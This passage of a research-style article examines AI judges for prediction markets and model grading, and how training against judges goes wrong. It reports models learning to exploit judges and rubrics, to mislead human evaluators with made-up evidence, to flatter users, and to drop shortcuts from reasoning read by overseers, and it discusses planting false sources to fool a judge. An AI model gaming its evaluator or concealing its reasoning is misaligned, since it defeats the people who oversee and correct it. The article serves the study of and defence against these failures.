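Kota used a larger and more ordinary set of questions, with Kalshi's own decisions as the answer key. All 1,189 had closed after May 2025, and 59% had resolved to No. Three models received identical search results, published no later than a day after the resolution date. (Kota's text calls the OpenAI model GPT-5 Nano, but the tables call it GPT-4o. All three models are far behind today's best.)

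| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 81.2% |
| OpenAI's model | 82.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 82.4% |
| Majority vote | 82.9% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 83.4% |
| Vote after a debate | 76.1% |

The weighted vote got only 12 more questions right than DeepSeek alone. Kota calls this improvement significant, but the reported tests compare voting methods with each other and with debate, not with DeepSeek, so the gain could be luck.

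Voting helped much less than it would have if the models' errors had been independent, because the models tended to fail on the same questions. If three judges are each right 82% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 91% of the time. But when DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong in 77% of cases. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69.

A standard formula from survey statistics gives a feel for what this costs. If m judges' errors have a pairwise correlation r, averaging their verdicts reduces random error about as much as averaging this many independent ones:

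**m / [1 + (m − 1)r]**

With three judges and a correlation of 0.6, that is 1.4 judges. Even a thousand such judges would be worth less than 1.7.

Many of the shared errors came from the shared evidence. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of *Saturday Night Live* that season. The search returned ten articles about the season's hosts, none of which mentioned Powell, and all three models answered No, but he did host. On a question about the S&P 500 stock index, the search found only old forecasts, and the models again treated the lack of confirmation as a No. Kota's prompt made them choose Yes or No, so they could not report that the evidence was insufficient.

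Accuracy also depended heavily on the subject. The weighted vote was right on 93% of sports questions, whose results are easy to find, but on only 58% of questions about companies.

### Did the debate do the damage?

In Kota's debate, each model first answered alone, then read the other two models' reasoning and could change its answer. Accuracy fell to 76%, which Kota plausibly attributes to confident models with wrong answers talking others out of right ones. Kota contrasts these results with earlier work in which debate raised accuracy on arithmetic from about 70% to 95%. Models can check a correct calculation step by step, but two readings of an ambiguous article may sound equally convincing.

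Kota's own figures don't support this explanation, however. Only 88 answers changed during the debates, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. That is a net loss of two correct answers, while the final verdicts contained 81 more errors than the simple majority vote. Kota's accuracy tables imply that nearly all of those errors were on questions where the models had agreed before the debate began:

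| | Vote without debate | Vote after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Models agreed from the start | 114 wrong of 978 | 198 wrong of 1,002 |
| Models disagreed at first | 89 wrong of 211 | 86 wrong of 187 |
| Total | 203 wrong | 284 wrong |

The models were already doing worse before they saw each other's arguments. OpenAI's model, for example, was right on about 75% of questions in the first round of the debate, compared with 82% when it worked alone. Something else must have differed between the two experiments, possibly the prompt, since Kota's appendix lists separate prompts for the debate. The study therefore shows that this debate system performed badly, but not that debating made the judges worse. Still, the debate brought no measurable benefit, so a platform choosing between the two would do better with separate votes.

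### Letting the judge look for evidence

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) used AI judges that could search the web. Three copies of an agent running Gemini 3 Pro resolved 1,499 forecasting questions, and an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 also judged the 131 where the copies disagreed.

An expert forecaster then carefully resolved 100 of the questions, chosen at random. The automatic system had made four errors on these, and the researchers estimate its error rate at 4.9% (95% interval 1.6% to 9.8%). This is much lower than Kota's 17%, but the questions were also easier to resolve, because other AI agents had written them and thrown out any that they didn't rate as very likely to be resolvable by an agent.

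In two of the four errors, the expert annulled the question because the named source had not published the necessary data. The system caught only one of three such cases. The Gemini agents on their own would have annulled none of the 1,499 questions, and all five annulments came from Claude.

The agents also struggled to confirm that something had not happened. One question asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five people or organisations connected with Venezuela to a sanctions list. There might be no article about this even if it happened, so finding none proves little. The answer was in a searchable database, but most of the agents the researchers used could not fill in search forms reliably.

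### Fixing the judge before trading starts

In a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, Stanford political economist Andrew Hall proposes that prediction markets commit to an AI judge in advance. Whoever creates a market would record on a blockchain the exact model version, the prompt and the sources the model may use, so that traders could inspect them before betting. When the market was due to be settled, the model would run and its output would decide who got paid. The publisher is the cryptocurrency arm of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in the prediction market Kalshi, so it stands to gain if people trust prediction markets more.

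The proposal has several attractions. The model would own no UMA tokens, nobody could bribe it, and Polymarket couldn't issue a clarification after seeing which side would benefit. Traders could also test how the model would apply the rule by giving it hypothetical news reports. In the Strategy market, they could have asked in April how it would resolve the market if the company sold bitcoin in May and disclosed the sale in June.

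But somebody would still have to decide what counts as the truth when writing the prompt. Hall begins with a market on Venezuela's presidential election, where the government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner while the opposition and outside observers alleged fraud. The model's answer may depend on whether the prompt tells it to follow official information or credible reporting.

Hall accepts that models make mistakes but argues that a judge only has to be predictable, because traders can allow for its known quirks. That would be fair to traders but less helpful to everyone who reads the price as the chance of the event, since the price would also include the chance that a quirk affects the ruling.

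**Reproducibility.** Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets* objects that the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. Graphics processors perform many calculations at once, and tiny differences in their order can change the answer. A trader who lost could rerun the judge and get the opposite verdict. In the tests by Wen and colleagues, Qwen Max gave the same answer in all three runs on 96% of the disputed questions, but GPT-4o did so on only 64%.

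Bankless points to EigenAI, a service for running AI models, whose developers report identical outputs in all 10,000 test runs after standardising the hardware and rewriting some of the software. This would let anyone verify that the operator ran the agreed model, provided someone also saves the web pages the model read. It would not make the answer more accurate. If a market runs for several years, a company may withdraw the model before the market closes. Using a model whose weights anyone can download would avoid this.

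**Planted evidence.** Hall concedes that someone could plant a false story in one of the judge's sources, especially a small one, and recommends using many sources. A fixed model also lets attackers rehearse in a way that a human panel doesn't. Anyone can download the model, or pay to use it, and privately test hundreds of fake articles until one produces the desired verdict.

Hall cites the false edit to the map of Ukraine as an example of what goes wrong today, but an AI judge told to read that map would have seen the same false advance. Using several models offers some protection. Kota suggests that if a planted source fooled two models out of three, the split vote could alert a person. If all the models read and believed the same false article, the vote would not split and no one would be alerted.

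### How well judges grade AI outputs

Several studies from 2026 compare AI judges with people who graded the same work. Peng and colleagues hired annotators to check whether AI-written research reports and records of coding work met specific requirements. Nagl and colleagues had three reviewers mark each of 45 law exam answers without knowing who or what had written them.

*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen et al., 2026) gave AI agents copies of hacked computers to investigate, then scored their reports on points such as whether the agent had found a particular malicious file. Three AI judges scored every report, and a security expert independently scored a sample. *BaitBench* (Prasad, Anto et al., 2026) gave agents data-analysis tasks containing a tempting shortcut. Two AI judges decided whether each agent had engaged in reward hacking, meaning it earned a high score without doing what the score was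 meant to measure.

| Study | What people checked | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 1,615 requirements for research reports | 94.7% for the best judge |
| Peng and colleagues | 843 requirements for coding work | 89.4% for the best judge |
| Wang and colleagues | 60 scoring points, ten reports for each | Correlation of 0.96 |
| Nagl and colleagues | 45 law exam answers | Correlation of 0.76 |
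| Prasad and colleagues | 23 deliberately hard cases of possible reward hacking | 18 of 23 (78%) |

Peng and colleagues averaged sensitivity and specificity for each kind of requirement, then averaged those results across all kinds. For a judge at 89.4%, s + c − 1 is about 0.79, so a true difference of ten points between two coding agents would appear as about eight. The annotators scored 94.5% and 90.5% against the final labels, which settled their disagreements. The best AI judges were therefore about as reliable as one careful group of people, at least on requirements clear enough to have a definite answer, since the researchers had removed the others.

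Some of the variation in the table comes from the tasks. A security expert and a model can both verify that a report names a certain file. The quality of a legal argument is much more open to dispute. The three human reviewers' highest and lowest marks for the same exam answer differed by 23.9 points on average, so no judge could agree closely with all three. The AI judge's marks were, on average, neither higher nor lower than the reviewers'.

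The choice of runs to check affects a judge's measured accuracy just as much. The two judges in BaitBench agreed with each other on 93.6% of 1,258 runs. The researchers then collected human verdicts, mostly on difficult runs and ones where the judges had disagreed. Of the 25 runs with clear verdicts from everyone, the judges agreed with each other on 23, and with the people on 18 of those 23 (78%). If 10% of all runs were this hard and the judges were right on 99% of the rest, their overall accuracy would be about 97%. Both figures would be correct, but the 78% is more relevant to a developer who wants to catch subtle cheating.

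Correlations have their own version of this problem. If the true scores have a standard deviation σ and the judge's errors have a standard deviation d, the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones is

**σ / √(σ² + d²)**

An AI judge can seem accurate on a mix of very good and very bad answers but fail to rank several good ones correctly, because the same errors matter more when answers are close in quality. For example, if a judge's errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, its scores have a correlation of 0.95 with the true scores when the true scores have a standard deviation of 30 points, but only 0.77 when they have a standard deviation of 12.

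An AI judge's performance also depends on what it is grading. In the German law study, the judge's marks had a correlation with human marks of 0.76 for answers written by people, some with AI assistance, and 0.64 for answers written entirely by AI. Nagl and colleagues also compared the judge with the five reviewers, using the marks of whoever had set each case as the standard. The judge did at least as well as three of the five on the human-written answers but worse than all five on the AI-written ones. There were only 15 AI-written answers, so this difference may not hold up. If it does, it is a problem for developers, who mostly need judges to grade AI-written answers.

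In BaitBench, the two judges agreed least on a task with random data and random labels with even odds, where there was nothing to learn and an honest agent should score about 50%. One judge flagged 21% of these runs as reward hacking and the other flagged 12%. They mostly differed over how far above 50% a score had to be before luck was no longer a good explanation. The smallest version had 20 test items, and guessing gets 13 or more of them right about 13% of the time. Stating a cutoff in the rubric would probably have removed much of this disagreement.

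### Changing the answer without changing its merit

A developer can also test a judge by editing an answer and checking whether the verdict changes when it should. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) tested four judges this way in *Judge Reliability Harness*. They added blank lines and spaces, paraphrased answers and made them longer or shorter, none of which should affect the grade. They also rewrote some answers to reverse the correct verdict.

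On one set of safety tests, the judges gave the expected verdict for 83% of unchanged answers but only half of the reversed ones. On records of AI agents at work, Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 of 16 violations the researchers had planted, while the other three judges caught 14. The judges were more reliable when giving yes-or-no verdicts than when scoring student essays from 1 to 6, where they were often a point off the expected score.

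The essay results don't really support Dev and colleagues' conclusion that changes in formatting cause larger drops than changes in wording. Judges gave the expected score to only 38% of the unaltered essays, compared with between 35% and 53% of the reformatted ones, depending on the change. They were poor at giving the exact score with or without extra blank lines. Most of the tests also used only about ten answers, so one verdict moved the result by about ten percentage points.

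### Position, length and family resemblance

**Position bias** is a tendency to favor an answer because of where it appears. Suppose a judge compares pairs of equally good answers and picks the first one 60% of the time. A developer who always puts the new model's answer first will conclude that the new model wins 60% of comparisons. The remedy is to run every comparison in both orders, count a win only if the same answer wins both times, and treat any other result as a tie. This doubles the cost of running the judge.

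**Length bias** means rewarding an answer for being longer, even when the extra text adds nothing. The recent evidence is mixed. In the tests by Dev and colleagues, lengthening the answers reduced correct verdicts from 83% to 65% on one set of safety questions but coincided with an increase from 68% to 77% on another. Nagl and colleagues found that the strongest models sometimes wrote more than 2,000 words of shallow legal analysis, and their judge gave those answers at most half marks for applying the law to the facts. A detailed rubric probably helps, because a judge that must check for particular steps is less likely to reward length.

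**Self-preference** is a judge's tendency to favour output from its own model or related models. In BaitBench, the Claude and GPT judges were 0.8 and 2.5 percentage points more lenient than expected towards agents from their own companies, but both differences could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues also found little favouritism among judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. However, these judges were checking specific evidence, which leaves less room for favouritism than choosing the answer they like better.

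Self-preference may be part of a wider bias towards similar models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that AI judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. It also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

Suppose an AI judge grades two models that each answer 80% of questions correctly. On 10% of the questions, the first model gives a false answer that the judge would also give, while the second model gives the right one. The judge marks the first model correct and the second wrong on those questions. If it makes no other mistakes, the first model scores 90% and the second 70%. This gap arises because the judge shares some of the first model's errors, even if it has no preference for any company or writing style. The judge and the first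 model may share errors because they learned from the same web pages or from each other's output.

Choosing judges from different companies may help, but the size of the benefit depends on the source of the errors. Peng and colleagues found that the mistakes of three leading models overlapped by only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding. If the 16% is the share of all their mistakes that two judges have in common, and each judge is wrong on 8% of items, then one is wrong in about 28% of the cases where the other is. This is well above the 8% we would expect if their errors were independent, but far below the 77% that Kota found for DeepSeek and Llama.

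The difference probably arose because Peng's judges had all the evidence but misread it in different ways. In coding, GPT-5.4 tended to turn optional conditions into requirements, while Gemini and Claude more often overlooked missing steps. Kota's judges were often missing the same article. Developers should add a different model when judges misread the evidence in different ways, and a different search engine when they miss the same evidence.

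### When to ask a person

Disagreement among judges is a useful warning even when voting does little to correct it. Kota sorted the 1,189 market questions by whether the three models had agreed and whether their average confidence was above the median of 0.91:

| Models' answers | Questions | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous and confident | 563 | 2.1% |
| Unanimous but less confident | 415 | 24.6% |
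| Split | 211 | 42.2% |

The first group makes up 47% of the questions, and the models answered 97.9% of those correctly. Higher confidence indicated higher accuracy only when the models agreed. When they were split, they were wrong about equally often at high and low confidence.

Whether to pass a case to a person depends on what mistakes cost. Let e be the judge's chance of error on this kind of case, h the person's chance of error, C the cost of the person's time and L the loss from a wrong verdict. Accepting the judge's verdict costs eL on average, while asking a person costs C + hL. The person is worth paying if

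**e > h + C/L**

The expert who checked questions for Bosse and colleagues took 13 minutes per question on average, which costs $13 at $60 an hour. If people are wrong 2% of the time and a wrong verdict costs $1,000, a platform should ask a person whenever the AI judge's error rate is above 3.3%. For Kota's questions, that means accepting the unanimous, confident verdicts and sending the other 626 questions to people. Errors and staff time would then cost about $33,000 in total, compared with $39,000 if people decided every question and $203,000 if the platform always accepted the majority vote.

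If a wrong verdict costs only $20, the threshold rises to 67% and no group is worth sending to a person. If it costs more than about $10,000, even the confident verdicts should go to a person, but this conclusion depends on the person being very slightly more accurate than the models. If people were wrong on 3% of those easy questions, the platform should not send them to a person, however much a wrong verdict costs.

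h should therefore be estimated from the kind of case that people will receive. Questions that split three models are likely to be hard for people too, and to take them longer than 13 minutes. With a human error rate of 10%, referring both of the weaker groups in the $1,000 example would still make sense, but the total cost would rise to about $83,000.

It may also be better to let people decide before they see the model's reasoning. Kota cites an experiment in which an AI system's explanations made people more likely to accept its recommendations, correct or not.

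If a platform refers only doubtful cases to people, nobody checks the verdicts that are unanimous, confident and wrong. Kota's data contain 12 of these. A platform can estimate how common they are by also sending people a random sample of the confident verdicts. If people check 300 and find no mistakes, the platform can be about 95% sure that the error rate among confident verdicts is below 1%. It would need to repeat this whenever it changed the model, the prompt or the mix of questions, because the error rate could then be quite different.

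## Training an AI system to satisfy its judge

A judge that is right about 99% of a model's ordinary answers can be wrong about most of the answers the developer ends up using. Developers keep the highest-scoring answers or train the model to write more like them, but an answer can score high because it is good or because the judge overrates answers of that kind. Accuracy tests usually miss this problem because they use answers from models that weren't trained against that judge.

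### Picking the top score

Suppose the true quality of a model's answers is spread evenly between 0 and 10, and a judge scores 99% of them exactly right. The other 1% have a true quality of 0, but the judge gives them a 10 because they contain a trick, such as an invented citation. The developer has the model write n answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest score.

The chosen answer contains the trick whenever at least one of the n answers does, which has probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. If none does, the best of n answers has an average quality of 10n/(n + 1). The average true quality of the chosen answer is therefore

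**0.99ⁿ · 10n/(n + 1)**

| Answers to choose from | Chance that the chosen one contains the trick | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5.05 | 4.95 |
| 10 | 10% | 9.18 | 8.22 |
| 100 | 63% | 9.96 | 3.62 |
| 500 | 99% | 10.00 | 0.07 |

Picking the answer the judge scores highest helps a lot when there are 10 to choose from. With 100, the result is worse than the first answer the model writes, even though the judge's scores still go up.

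Some people attack AI judges on purpose, but training can teach a model to exploit a judge's weak points without any attacker. The model writes several answers to each question, the judge scores them, and each update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If answers that use a trick to fool the judge reliably score above the rest, a habit that began in 1% of answers can spread to nearly all of them.

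### True quality rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its score as the true quality. They used its comparisons of pairs of answers to train other, mostly much smaller reward models. Then they optimized a language model against one of these, either by picking the best of n answers or by training. The score they optimized, called the proxy score, kept rising, while the true score rose and then fell.

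To measure how far the optimized model had moved from the original, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is zero if both models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as they differ more. For the best of n answers it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for 10 answers and 3.6 for 100. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gain in true quality was close to

**d(α − βd)** for the best of n answers, and

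**d(α − β ln d)** for training.

Here α reflects how quickly quality improves at first, and β how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. If quality peaked with 10 answers to choose from, the gain would be gone at about 740. In the example with the trick, it is gone at about 70. The training curve returns to zero at about 7.4 times the divergence of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

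Larger reward models and more data led to better true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models learned almost nothing. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how far to optimize against a proxy, given the number of human comparisons used to train it.

Gao and colleagues show that if quality and the judge's errors are independent and normally distributed, choosing higher scores always raises expected quality, but by less than the scores suggest. If errors vary as much as quality does, each extra point of score raises expected quality by half a point. Since true quality fell in their experiments, the judge's errors must have been of another kind, such as rare but very large ones.

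A judge's average accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will work in training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on errors in training judges, cites a checklist-based judge that scored lower than specialized reward models on a standard test of accuracy but produced better models when they were trained on its verdicts.

The rise and fall also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds nearly the same curve for methods that train a model directly on people's preferences. Correcting for answer length, a well-known weakness of such training, did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

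### People accept more wrong answers

Gao's experiments used a model in place of human evaluators, so they left open whether training would also mislead people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 35 freelancers and 10 students. The freelancers had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage. The students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests on it.

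For the questions, the researchers trained one model on a reward model built from careful human evaluations and another on one built from Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest available tests, because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. Training barely improved correctness, but people approved the models' work more often and accepted many more wrong answers:

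| What the model was trained on | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, careful human evaluations | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models wrote more consistent arguments for wrong answers and made up more convincing evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test a student wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's, but only the original's program failed the student's first test. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so a lack of effort doesn't explain these results.

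These were small models by current standards, and evaluators with more time might have done better. But models trained on true correctness misled people far less, which suggests that the flawed training signal caused most of the problem.

The result also undermines the usual correction for a fallible authority. Suppose half of a model's programs are right both before and after training, and evaluators accept 80% of the right ones. If they accept 29.6% of the wrong programs before training and 47.9% afterwards, their approval rate rises from 55% to 64%. A developer who corrects both approval rates with the error rates measured before training will conclude that the share of right programs rose from 50% to 68%, although it stayed at 50%.

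### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI saw that something was wrong, so it changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

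OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on whether users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI's early assessment was that the thumbs data may have been only one of several causes.

The tests before release did not catch the problem. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, and its general tests looked good. It also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But that trial measured much the same thing as the new reward, which was whether users approved, so a model that has learned to win approval by flattery should do well on both.

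Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. The company released it anyway because the user data was positive, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for flattery, to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, and to give more weight to testers' impressions even when the metrics are good.

### Learning to game a rubric

Training on thumbs-up data rewards whatever users like. A rubric is more specific, but a model can learn to satisfy an AI judge on each item without writing a better answer.

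Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and scientific questions with either a weak or a strong AI judge. Three leading models from different companies checked the judges' verdicts. Before training, the weak judge wrongly credited about 10% of the medical criteria. All three checkers rejected 39% of the criteria that the weak judge began to credit in the first 25 steps of training, and 65% by the end. With the strong judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

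The judges' errors fell into three groups of similar size: accepting an answer that met only part of a requirement, crediting an answer with a claim it never made, and accepting an answer that was only roughly on topic. The proportions were nearly the same for both judges, but the weak judge made about seven times as many errors.

Even the strong judge could not make up for a poor rubric. The three checkers preferred the trained medical model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 9% rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out.

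In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) followed a similar training run with two judges. A cheap judge supplied the reward, and a stronger one from another company, which cost at least 20 times as much per word, graded the model on a separate medical test every 20 steps. Both scores rose at first, but the strong judge's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's kept rising to 72%. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

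Yang and colleagues address this by ignoring a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step, so a template that satisfies "well-organized" is rewarded only some of the time. But if three criteria are nearly the same, dropping each with a probability of 50% removes all three only 12.5% of the time. They therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which worked even better.

For the largest model they trained, which had 8 billion parameters, dropping half the criteria at random gave these scores from the strong judge:

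| Test | Best score with the full rubric | Late average with the full rubric | Late average with half the criteria dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 31.2% | 28.2% | 30.1% |
| Science | 67.5% | 50.4% | 57.4% |

Dropping criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it, recovering about two-thirds of the medical loss and two-fifths of the science loss. Ending the ordinary run at its peak would have beaten both late averages, so the method is most useful to a developer who can't tell when to stop.

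Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RAR²*, deal with a different weakness, which is that a judge may contradict itself. They have the judge assess each answer five times on every criterion. If φ is the correlation between two verdicts on the same answer, the share of the variation in the average of K verdicts that reflects stable differences between answers is

**Kφ / [1 + (K − 1)φ]**

With φ at 0.3, this share is 30% for a single verdict and 68% for the average of five. The method keeps a criterion in the reward only if the share is likely enough to be at least half. On a set of medical conversations, the judge was unstable on more than 40% of the criteria. Compared with averaging five verdicts on every criterion, filtering raised average test scores from 30.6% to 33.7% for a smaller model and from 43.9% to 47.5% for a larger one.

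These are solid gains, but they come from removing noise. If a template fools the judge in the same way every time, the verdicts are stable and the filter keeps the criterion. Making the judge more consistent can also make its verdicts worse. Removing the randomness from them led the judge to contradict itself less but also to agree with experts less often.

The two studies also found different results for POW3R, an older method that gives more weight to criteria on which a model's answers differ. In Yang's medical test it scored 27.0%, worse than using the full rubric unchanged. In Yin's tests it beat the ordinary rubric for both models. One likely reason is that Yin and colleagues tested on new questions from the same collections they had trained on, while Yang and colleagues used a different test and a stronger judge. A remedy for gaming should have to pass a test like Yang's, because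 a model that has learned the patterns one rubric rewards may also do well on similar rubrics.

### When shortcuts disappear from the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check whether a high score came from a shortcut. This works only if training doesn't teach the model to leave shortcuts out of that reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results. Terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks left unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

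Suppose 100 of every 1,000 solutions used a shortcut at the start, and that number rose by the same 26%, to 126. Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would fall from 89 to 80, while unmentioned ones would rise from 11 to 46. A developer who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would think the penalty had worked.

In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so it is fairly likely that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning it. Hiding the reasoning from whatever assigns the reward is an easy precaution that keeps the reasoning informative for developers.

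Developers could also use a model's openly written reasoning to find mistakes in the answer key. The reasoning may support one answer while the model gives another because it predicts that the grader will accept that one, as the human simulator in the work on eliciting latent knowledge would. If the accepted answer is wrong, training rewards a false answer. Some of these mismatches will reveal such mistakes, but developers would lose this information if they penalized the model for reasoning openly.

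### Comparing the remedies

The simplest check is a held-out judge, a second judge whose verdicts are never used in training. Yang and colleagues used one and found that quality had peaked hundreds of steps before training ended. They graded only every 20 steps, which limited the extra work. A developer who uses the held-out judge to pick the best of 30 saved versions is also optimizing against it, though much more weakly than by training on its verdicts, so a third judge should grade the chosen version.

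A held-out judge also fails if it shares the first judge's weaknesses. *Checking the Checkers* describes models trained against judges that reason before giving a verdict. These models learned to fool the held-out judge too, and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative writing test. Auditing the training may help. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers planted eight known biases in a judge to see when training would exploit them. According to *Checking the Checkers*, training exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and an AI agent that audited the runs flagged all six. Real biases are probably harder to spot than planted ones.

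**Fresh human audits.** People can notice problems that nobody thought to put in a rubric, as OpenAI's testers did. But the evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues were also human, so auditors need more time or better evidence than the original labellers had. They also have to check the outputs that the developer will use. In the example with the trick, an audit of ordinary answers would find a 1% error rate, even though 63% of the answers chosen from sets of 100 are worthless.

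Auditors should therefore measure the judge's error rates again after training. With only about 110 wrong programs from before training and 110 from after, a developer would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the false-acceptance rate from 30% to 48%. Identifying the wrong programs is harder, because it requires a better test than the one used in training.

A developer can limit optimization by stopping training early or by penalizing the model for moving away from its original behaviour. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty had about the same effect on true quality as stopping early, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings. With either method, the developer must know roughly where true quality peaks, which the training judge's score won't show.

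Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no second judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap narrows as the model absorbs the rubric. With the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing partway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the three checkers' scores peaked. This warning is easy to compute, but it can't detect whether the rubric itself rewards the wrong things.

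Another way to limit optimization is to change only a model's written instructions. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026), one model repeatedly rewrote another's instructions to earn a higher reward. When the reward favoured cheating, the instructions often described the cheating in plain language. Deleting those passages reduced cheating and improved true performance. Biddulph and Carroll chose tasks with simple exploits and told the model doing the deleting what to look for, so an unfamiliar exploit would be a harder test. Ordinary training usually reached higher rewards, though it needed 20 to 160 times as many model runs.

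**Later outcomes.** A developer could wait to see whether an answer worked instead of relying on how good it looks to a judge now. In its first statement on GPT-4o, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". For code, a developer could check whether an accepted change needed a fix within a few months, as Barnett did. A program that breaks in use would then count as a failure, however readable or convincing it looked.

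Waiting for outcomes has drawbacks besides the delay. Developers see outcomes only for answers that somebody used, so they learn little about the ones people rejected, and by the time the outcomes arrive they describe an older model. A badly chosen outcome can also reward the wrong behavior. If OpenAI rewarded ChatGPT for users who come back a month later, it could train the model to make people dependent on ChatGPT. Most developers would find it more practical to keep training on quick verdicts and use later outcomes to check the judge. If the answers the judge scored highest turn out no better after three months than those it scored in the middle, the developer should stop using that judge for training.
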